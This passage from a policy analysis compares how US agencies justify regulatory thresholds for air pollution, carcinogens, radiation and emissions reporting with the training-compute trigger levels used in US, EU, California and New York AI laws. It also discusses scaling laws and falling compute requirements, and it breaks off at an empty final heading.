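Legal scholars have made the 1999 objection as a criticism of policy, separate from the constitutional question. In *Shifting Sands* (2004), Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant argue that EPA presented its choice of the 1997 particle and ozone limits as scientific when science could not settle it. Scientists can estimate how many people will die at 15 µg/m³ and how many at 12, but their studies cannot show which number of deaths is acceptable. EPA never explained why the deaths that remained under its limits were acceptable when those it prevented were not. In their view, relying on science allowed the agency to avoid stating a policy and to apply its reasons inconsistently.

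Critics also suspect that cost influences the decision without anyone admitting it. They argue that if only health counted and every microgram did harm, EPA should lower the limit to the background level. EPA always sets it well above that level, and an Administrator who did so because of the expense could not lawfully give that as the reason.

There is good evidence that cost has affected whether EPA revises a standard. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Obama White House told EPA in 2011 not to finish an early revision of the ozone limit, citing "regulatory costs and burdens". No comparable document shows that cost affected the choice of 9 µg/m³. Regan said he had less confidence in the benefits of a stricter limit, and that could be the whole explanation. But if cost did affect the choice, the ban on considering it would keep it out of the written reasons, where opponents could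 challenge it.

Defenders of the present system reply that a duty to give reasons can restrain an agency even without a formula. EPA has to publish its evidence, answer its advisers and critics, and explain any change in policy. The D.C. Circuit insists that these requirements are "not toothless". In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), it sent back EPA's 2006 decision to keep the annual fine-particle standard at 15 µg/m³, because the agency had not adequately explained how that level would protect children and other vulnerable people. In its next decision, EPA lowered the standard to 12 µg/m³.

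That case involved a limit the court thought might be too weak. The Office of the Kentucky Attorney General notes that the D.C. Circuit has never struck down a tighter primary standard as unreasonable on the evidence. The duty to give reasons may therefore restrain EPA more when it leaves a limit alone than when it lowers one. Or EPA may have tightened limits only when it had strong evidence. There have been too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

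A stated level of acceptable risk would answer the critics more directly, but it would not remove the need for judgment. Suppose EPA announced that fine particles may cause no more than 5 per cent of deaths among older people. If each microgram had the same proportional effect all the way down to zero, which no study can confirm, the highest acceptable exposure would be

exposure = 10 × ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln(hazard ratio per 10 µg/m³)

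The ratio Di and colleagues found for the whole Medicare population, 1.073, gives 7.3 µg/m³, while their ratio for people in cleaner air, 1.136, gives 4.0 µg/m³. EPA would still have to choose between the ratios, and someone would have to defend the 5 per cent.

The same calculation, run backwards, estimates the deaths from particles at the present limit. Among a million older people, of whom 50,000 die each year, breathing air at 9 µg/m³ would account for about 3,100 deaths with the first ratio and 5,400 with the second. These figures are rough because they extend the curve below the range of the data and count particles from natural sources. But an Administrator would have to defend this kind of number in public if the law required him to say how much risk is acceptable. Under *Whitman* and *Kentucky v. EPA*, he can instead explain how confident he is in the studies.

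## Other rules for setting limits and reporting levels

Several US laws define where to set a limit more precisely than the Clean Air Act does for fine particles. Some set it at zero, at a stated risk of cancer, or at the level where further cuts would cost too much. Levels that trigger reporting or permitting requirements are more like an AI trigger level, and regulators can choose them without knowing where harm begins.

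### A ban at any level

In 1958 Congress required companies to show that a food additive is safe before selling it. Under the law's Delaney clause, no additive counts as safe if it is found to cause cancer in people or animals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore never has to decide how much cancer is acceptable.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FDA had no power to make exceptions to a matching ban for colourings, although the court accepted that the risks were tiny. The FDA had wanted to allow two dyes in cosmetics because it judged the danger trivial. It put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 9 million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. If all 240 million Americans had used the orange dye for life, about 0.01 cancers would have been expected. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of another dye,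 Red No. 3, because high doses had caused tumours in male rats, although it said the dye does not cause cancer in people by the same mechanism.

A ban is workable for a dye because manufacturers can leave it out. It was harder to apply to traces of pesticide in processed food, which chemists could detect in ever smaller amounts. In 1996 Congress replaced the ban for those traces with a test of "reasonable certainty" of no harm. A limit of zero is impossible for fine particles because natural sources alone keep the concentration above zero. The Delaney clause also doesn't help when a threshold is unknown for lack of evidence, since its ban applies only after someone has shown that the substance causes cancer.

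### A fixed acceptable risk

If a regulator states the highest acceptable risk and assumes that risk is proportional to exposure, it can calculate the limit by dividing that risk by the risk per unit of exposure. EPA estimates that breathing 1 µg/m³ of benzene, a chemical in petrol that causes leukaemia, for a lifetime adds between 2.2 and 7.8 cancers per million people. A risk of one in a million therefore corresponds to between 0.13 µg/m³ (1 ÷ 7.8) and 0.45 µg/m³ (1 ÷ 2.2), and a risk of one in 10,000 to between 13 and 45 µg/m³.

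EPA used both risk levels in its 1989 rules on benzene from industrial plants. It presumed that a lifetime risk of up to about one in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person. It then tried to bring as many people as possible below one in a million, and at this second step it considered cost and feasibility. Congress kept this approach when it rewrote the law on toxic air pollutants in 1990. No study could show that one in 10,000 is the right figure, but the public can see what risk the agency accepted and dispute it.

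The same figures would be useless for fine particles. Under the hazard ratio for the whole Medicare population, a 5 per cent share of deaths corresponds to 7.3 µg/m³, and one death in 10,000 corresponds to about 0.014 µg/m³. Even the lowest estimate of the natural background is more than thirty times that second level. At the present limit of 9 µg/m³, particles would account for about 6 per cent of older people's deaths under the same ratio, about 600 times the upper figure for benzene. The comparison is imperfect, because many deaths from particles occur in old age. But an Administrator who adopted an acceptable risk for particles would have to explain why it was hundreds of times higher than the one EPA uses for benzene.

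### Proof of significant risk first

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also regulated benzene, and in 1978 it cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. Most of the evidence of leukaemia came from workers who had breathed far more than 10 parts per million, and OSHA did not estimate how many deaths the cut would prevent.

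The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene decision. No opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, said that OSHA must first show that workers face a significant risk under the existing limit. For example, he said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant. He added that OSHA did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty" and could make cautious assumptions.

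After the ruling, OSHA calculated the risk. In 1987 it estimated that 45 years of work at 10 parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at 1 part per million. It then set the limit at 1 part per million again. The ruling had delayed the limit by nine years without changing it, but it forced OSHA to publish an estimate that others could check. The remaining risk was ten times the one in a thousand that Stevens had used as an example, because OSHA set the limit at the lowest feasible level.

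One part per million of benzene is about 3,200 µg/m³, at least 70 times the concentration that EPA treats as the upper limit of acceptable risk for a plant's neighbours. Workers breathe benzene for only part of the week, which explains some of the gap. Both agencies assumed that risk rises in a straight line with exposure, so most of the gap comes from the difference between their legal tests.

The benzene rule puts the burden of proof on the regulator. OSHA could meet it because researchers had followed exposed workers for decades. Without such data, a regulator could not show a significant risk even if one existed, so the existing level, or the lack of any limit, would stay in place.

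### As low as reasonably achievable

Radiation regulators have combined a limit with a duty to stay well below it where possible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and other users of radioactive material. Its yearly dose limits are 100 millirem for a member of the public and 5 rem (5,000 millirem) for a worker, according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026). A rem is a unit of radiation's biological effect. People typically receive 300 to 400 millirem a year from natural sources. Even below the limits, licensees must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

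Under ALARA, a plant can stop reducing doses before they reach zero, even if every dose does some harm. Suppose a plant will pay up to $5,000 to avoid one person-rem, meaning a dose of 1 rem to one person. A shield that costs $40,000 and spares its workers 20 person-rem costs $2,000 per person-rem, so the plant installs it. A second shield at the same price would spare only 2 more person-rem, at $20,000 each, so the plant does not install it. The result depends on how much the plant will pay to avoid a person-rem and on what shielding costs there, so two plants under the same limit can properly end up with different doses.

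The principle rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which each extra rem adds the same risk of cancer, even at the lowest doses. For fine particles, researchers have data at the concentrations where EPA sets its limit, but for radiation the model is largely an assumption at low doses. In its July 2026 proposal to rewrite its radiation rules, the NRC quotes an international expert body's finding that cancer risk among atomic-bomb survivors is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, chance and small biases hide any effect. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers without any extra dose, and a commonly used estimate is that each rem adds 5 cancer deaths per 10,000 people. In a group of 10,000 people who each received 1 rem, researchers would therefore have to detect 5 extra deaths on top of an expected 2,000, when chance alone typically shifts the total by about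 40.

President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to reconsider both the model and ALARA. The Energy Department dropped ALARA from its own rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls it potentially the most significant revision of these rules since 1991. At the time, the agency expected to issue a final rule within months, according to McDermott (2026).

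The proposal would keep the dose limits and a linear model, because the NRC found no accepted alternative, but it would delete ALARA. The agency objects that nobody could tell when a dose was low enough. Licensees often spent much more to avoid a given dose than the NRC considered worthwhile in its own guidance, and inspectors could enforce the duty unevenly. The proposal would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which licensees must take progressively stricter precautions as doses pass set levels below the limit. These levels would be triggers that protect the limit, so their purpose would be clear even though no study has found a threshold at any of them.

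The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the change removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* argues that the agency is weakening protection while accepting the science behind it. The agency's own documents partly support the critics. Its press release describes the dose limits as "well below levels associated with known health effects", but the proposed rule cites a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of what a worker may receive each year.

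The linear model also implies that someone who received the full public limit of 100 millirem every year for 70 years would have a cancer risk of about 35 in 10,000, well above EPA's figure for benzene. Few people come near that dose, partly because of ALARA. The NRC estimates in its draft analysis that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year, which is little for a sector with some 100 gigawatts of reactors. The change is therefore easier to justify by clarity than by direct savings, unless it also speeds up construction of new reactors, as the administration hopes.

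### Weighing cost against benefit

EPA cannot consider cost when it sets an air standard, but in 1996 Congress told it to compare costs and benefits when it sets limits for drinking water. For drinking water, EPA first sets a health goal, which is normally zero for a carcinogen with no known safe dose. It then sets the limit as close to the goal as is feasible, unless it finds that the benefits would not justify the costs.

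Arsenic was the first major test. In 2001 EPA cut the limit from 50 micrograms per litre to 10, although it judged that water suppliers could get down to 3. It compared these yearly totals for four levels.

| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Cost ($ million) | Benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67–77 | 66–75 |
| 10 | 180–206 | 140–198 |
| 5 | 415–472 | 191–356 |
| 3 | 698–792 | 214–491 |

Lowering the limit from 10 to 5 micrograms would have added about $235 to $266 million in costs and only $51 to $158 million in benefits. Rising costs give a reason to stop at 10 even though a straight-line relation between exposure and risk gives none. Each further microgram costs more to remove than the last but saves about as many people. This reason is less decisive than it looks, because even at 10 the priced benefits fell slightly short of the costs over most of the range, and EPA relied on health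 benefits it could not price to justify the limit.

Most of the benefit in such analyses comes from lives saved. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life. EPA estimated that the 9 µg/m³ particle limit would have net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032, after subtracting costs of about $0.6 billion. It published these figures to meet a White House requirement and did not use them to choose the limit.

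EPA has since stopped making estimates of this kind. In an economic analysis for a rule on gas-burning turbines, released on 12 January 2026, it said it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) cites an agency email and reports that the change covers every proposal from EPA's air office. EPA argued that its past estimates lacked ranges or other qualifications and so suggested more knowledge than it had (Carrier Management, 2026). The agency will still count the tons of pollution. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on health, and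 reports that EPA says it will resume putting a money value on these benefits once its models are good enough.

EPA is right that the estimates are uncertain. In the earlier example of a cut from 12 to 9 µg/m³, the number of deaths avoided varied about fourfold with the choice of hazard ratio. But the agency could show that uncertainty with a range, as it did in its 2024 analysis of the turbine rule, which put benefits at $27 to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, defends the earlier methods as peer-reviewed. If the benefits of the 9 µg/m³ limit were only a tenth of EPA's estimate, they would still be about $4.6 billion, more than seven times the costs. If EPA states only the costs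 in dollars, a reader who compares totals will in effect count the health benefits as zero.

The change matters for rules on power plants, vehicles and other sources, where EPA can often consider cost. It does not directly affect the limit of 9, but most of the reductions needed to meet that limit have to come from these rules.

### Reporting and permitting levels

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that American industry releases. In covered industries, a site with at least ten full-time employees must report on a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. EPA has set lower levels for chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, including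 100 pounds for lead and 10 for mercury.

These levels are based on the amount of a chemical a site handles, not the amount that escapes. A well-run plant may therefore have to report while a smaller, leakier one does not. But managers already know how much of a chemical they buy. They can't know how much escapes until someone measures or estimates it, and the report exists to provide that figure. Training compute is likewise an input that a developer can count before anyone knows what harm the model might do.

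Other levels trigger heavier duties. A plant is a "major source" of hazardous air pollutants if it emits, or could emit, 10 tons a year of any one of them or 25 tons of any combination. It must then match the emission control that the best-performing plants of its type achieve. Congress set the same 10-ton and 25-ton levels for nearly 190 pollutants, though some are far more toxic than others. EPA may set a lower level for a particular pollutant.

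Companies respond to where such a line is set. Since 2020, EPA has let a major source leave the programme if it gets below the 10-ton and 25-ton thresholds, so a plant at 12 tons has a reason to cut to 9. But a plant whose required controls have already brought it down to 2 tons can also leave, and unless another rule stops it, it can then let its emissions rise to just under 10.

### Choosing a level by how much it covers

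A regulator can choose a reporting level without a threshold for harm, as EPA did for greenhouse gases in 2009. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a large plant or a small one, so in principle no plant is too small to matter. EPA still had to decide which sites should measure and report their emissions, and it compared four levels in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

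According to the 2009 proposal, a reporting level of 100,000 tonnes a year would have covered roughly 6,600 sites and about 53 per cent of national emissions. A level of 25,000 would have covered roughly 13,200 sites and 56 per cent. Lowering the level to 10,000 would have added some 7,600 sites, and lowering it again to 1,000 would have added another 39,000, but each step would have raised the share of emissions covered by only a percentage point or two. EPA chose 25,000, rejecting 100,000 because the higher level would have missed much of some industries. Suppliers of fuel and industrial gases also report the emissions that their products will cause. Including these suppliers, EPA expected the programme to cover about 85 per cent of national emissions.

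The method requires only data on how emissions are distributed among sites. It works well here because a few thousand large sites emit so much. If every site emitted about the same amount, halving the number of reporting sites would halve the emissions covered, and no level would stand out. A regulator also can't tell from coverage whether the reports are worth their cost, which depends on how they are used.

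About 8,200 large emitters now report their greenhouse gas emissions (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*), but EPA wants to end most of the reporting programme. In September 2025 it proposed to abolish reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories and suspend it until 2034 for much of the oil and gas industry. In February 2026, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (EPA, 2026) moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October and left the rest of the proposal for later. *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* (Jones, 2026) reports that the repeal was still only a proposal on 13 October, and that ending the reports would not change any emission limit but could make it harder for communities to assess nearby plants.

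### A permitting level that covered too many

The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or substantially enlarge a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of an air pollutant, or 100 tons in some industries. Plants that could emit 100 tons a year also need a separate operating permit. For sulphur dioxide, these levels apply to large factories. Carbon dioxide is emitted in far greater quantities, so the boilers of a large hotel or apartment block can produce 100 tons a year.

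When EPA began regulating greenhouse gases from cars in 2010, it concluded that the permit requirements also applied to those gases. It estimated that applications for construction permits would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and the number of sites needing operating permits from fewer than 15,000 to about 6 million. EPA thought this would overwhelm the permitting authorities, so it raised the permit threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons for most sources.

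In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that EPA could not replace numbers that Congress wrote into the Act. Scalia, writing for the Court, took the absurd number of permits as a sign that Congress never meant greenhouse gases to trigger the permit requirement on their own. But EPA could still require greenhouse-gas controls at plants that needed a construction permit anyway because of their other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83 per cent of greenhouse-gas emissions from stationary sources such as factories and power plants. Including the plants covered by EPA's level of 100,000 tons would have raised the share to only 86 per cent.

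## Training compute: the laws that use it and how well it predicts harm

Governments have set trigger levels for AI models at 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. They chose these numbers mainly by looking at the models of the time, much as EPA chose its greenhouse-gas reporting level by looking at which sites it would cover. More training compute generally makes a model more capable. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and a developer can make a model more or less dangerous without changing its training compute.

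### The trigger levels and their duties

President Biden set the first American trigger level in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union and two American states have also adopted trigger levels, and members of Congress have proposed federal laws.

| Instrument | Trigger level | Main duties above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
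| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about the training, share safety-test results, report how the company guards the model against theft | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption the developer can contest | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
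| European Commission guidelines (2025), "general-purpose" models | 10²³ FLOP, plus the ability to generate text, speech, images or video | Keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations; extra duties if the company's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents; larger companies also publish a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
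| New York, RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Federal bills: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | "Advanced" AI models | Submit to government evaluation; a regulator could block a dangerous model | Not enacted |

A developer whose model reaches the European level of 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety or society), and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also treat a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk, for instance because very many people use it. California's law has no such flexibility, because it defines a "frontier model" only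 by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) says this made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

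Congress has passed nothing comparable. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft from that month would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

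The three bills in the table are more demanding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for advanced models.

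### The reasons on record for each number

Biden's order gave no reason for choosing 10²⁶. It told the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report and to keep that definition up to date, and the number applied only until the department issued its definition. The threshold was well above the compute used to train any model then on the market, so the order was aimed at the next generation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of the American threshold.

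The EU set its level just below the leading models. In a December 2023 Q&A, the Commission said 10²⁵ FLOP would capture the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It said nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough, so it was reasonable to require more of their developers. The Act's preamble says the Commission should adjust the level as algorithms and hardware improve.

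The lower European level, 10²³ FLOP, comes from a rough conversion. The preamble describes a general-purpose model as one with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data. The Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as the approximate compute needed to train a model of that size. Under the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model would use that much compute if trained on about 17 trillion tokens (10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹)), which fits the preamble's "large amount of data". The Commission had proposed 10²² FLOP in a consultation draft three months earlier.

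California's compute threshold matches the one in Biden's order. The legislature had already used it in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has lighter duties but the same threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the new law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. From 2027 a state department must review the law's definitions every year. New York's legislature first passed a bill with a test based on the cost of training, and the governor then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law.

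None of these explanations includes an estimate of the harm to expect from a model at the chosen level, and the officials had no data from which to make one. Heim and Koessler (2024) support using compute in regulation, but they accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the risk from models at different amounts of compute is highly uncertain, so a low level may cover too many models and a high one too few.

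### How many models are above each level

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It estimates that two of them took more than 10²⁶. xAI's Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is at 1.5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch calls the Claude estimate speculative. Another 22 models may be above 10²⁵. The newest models on the list date from around mid-2025, so the true totals are now higher.

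Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, it estimated compute from the model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch tried the method on Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model whose training compute is known to be 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it got 1.5 × 10²⁵. That estimate is above the European level, while the true figure is below it.

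Outsiders now know even less about training compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writes that Epoch's estimates can be off by up to a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has an estimate. The companies know their own figures and could publish them immediately. Regulators may receive the figures in confidence, but the public can't check how many models a trigger level covers.

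Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated past trends and projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. By 2030 it projected 235, with a range of 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. In May 2025, Epoch AI already counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, the lowest European level, compared with 81 in its 2024 dataset. Part of that rise may come from a more thorough search.

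These are counts of training runs, and one developer may train several models above a level. The developer can reuse much of its testing and paperwork from one model to the next, so the burden on developers probably grows more slowly than the number of models, but a regulator still has to read each notification.

### The dispute over raising the European level

In 2025, France and Germany pushed for a threshold above 10²⁵ FLOP to reduce the burden on their own AI companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who usually favors stricter regulation, also supported a revision, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without reopening the AI Act.

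The Commission has moved slowly. When it proposed wider changes to the Act in November 2025, it left the compute threshold as it was, and the technology trade group CCIA complained that it had failed to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). In February 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission gave low priority to the other criteria for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Those criteria would matter most for a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

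By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). There is no sign that it has acted since. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed 10²⁵ as the level in force in September, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reviewed the Commission's recent work on the Act in late November without mentioning a change.

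Erben and colleagues make the most specific proposal, which is to raise the level to 10²⁶ and review it regularly, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). By Epoch's estimates up to mid-2025, that change would have cut the number of covered models from 33 to two. It would have removed GPT-4 and the first Gemini, the two models the Commission had in mind when it explained the existing level. Whether this would have been a loss depends on how dangerous models of that class have proved to be, which cannot be determined from their training compute.

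### What scaling laws measure

The main scientific argument for using compute comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 10 per cent, the loss is −ln 0.10, or 2.3, and if it was 50 per cent, the loss is 0.69. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large body of text.

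A simple scaling law has the form

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the avoidable error, which shrinks as compute grows. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used 1.9 for E in their experiments.

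Suppose E is 1.9, the avoidable error is 0.40 at 10²² FLOP, and every hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable error, so α is about 0.15. The table below uses these invented values. Its last column converts the loss into a typical probability for the right token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable error | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.40 | 2.30 | 10.0% |
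| 10²³ | 0.28 | 2.18 | 11.3% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.20 | 2.10 | 12.2% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.14 | 2.04 | 13.0% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.10 | 2.00 | 13.5% |

The loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, so the curve has no natural place to set a legal threshold, whether at 10²⁵ FLOP, 10²⁶ FLOP or anywhere else. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ would differ in loss by only about 0.004, yet under the AI Act only the second model's provider has to notify the Commission.

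Scaling laws, like the curves for fine particles, have no visible threshold, but they predict a model's error in predicting text, called loss, rather than deaths. A lower loss harms nobody by itself. To estimate harm from loss, a regulator would need to know which abilities improve as loss falls, who would use them, and how much damage those people could do given the defences in place. Heim and Koessler point out that lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and that people rely more heavily on capable models, so a failure matters more. Both points are plausible, but neither provides an estimate of deaths or cyberattacks at 10²⁵ FLOP.

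Harm could rise suddenly even if loss falls smoothly. For example, a cyberattack might need 50 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the attack in about 0.5 per cent of attempts (0.9⁵⁰). At 95 per cent per step it succeeds in about 8 per cent of attempts, and at 99 per cent in about 61 per cent. Real models can retry and correct mistakes, so their success rate may rise less abruptly, but the example shows why researchers can't use a graph of loss to find the point where harm begins.

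### The same capability for less compute

A capability that required 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would require less now, because researchers have found better model designs, training methods and data. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risk from AI.

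The gap between these estimates is enormous once it compounds. After three years, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ = 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP at the slow rate, or

10²⁵ ÷ 60³ = 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the fast rate.

Three years have passed since EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023. With chips that each achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the original run would take 10,000 chips about 29 days. After three years at the slow rate, 100 chips could do the job in about 107 days, which a small company could afford. At the fast rate, a single chip could do it in 32 hours, and no regulator could monitor everyone with access to one chip.

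Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt the fast rate. They started from an earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. They then trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. The innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that the untested ones contributed less than another factor of ten. The total gain at small scale was therefore under 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

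Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The biggest innovation was the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data explain 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains they could account for.

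If efficiency gains shrink at smaller scales, they should also shrink as the compute needed for a given capability falls, so multiplying a 60-fold gain by itself three times probably overstates the decline. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than those the laws cover, and left out improvements made after the first stage of training. The slow rate is safer to plan for, though even at that rate the compute needed for a capability that first took 10²⁵ operations would have fallen by a factor of 27.

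Because of this decline, regulators who want to keep covering the capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 should have lowered the level to about 3.7 × 10²³ by now, even on the slow estimate. To cover only the leading models, they should instead have raised it to about 6.4 × 10²⁶, because the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, or 64-fold in three years. The two levels are now about 1,700 times apart.

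Governments that want to raise the European level are thinking of the second aim, whereas someone worried about a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, should care about the first. Heim and Koessler list reasons to move the level in either direction. A regulator might raise it if models above it prove harmless, or if falling costs bring in small companies that can't bear the duties. A regulator might lower it as algorithms improve. The choice also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks, both of which can change while models stay the same.

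One proposed fix is to regulate "effective compute", which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 would have an effective compute of 2.7 × 10²⁵ in 2023 terms if efficiency had improved 3-fold a year, and 2.2 × 10²⁹ if it had improved 60-fold a year. The rate of improvement is disputed, so a law can't use a measure that depends so heavily on it.

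### Distillation and compute spent in use

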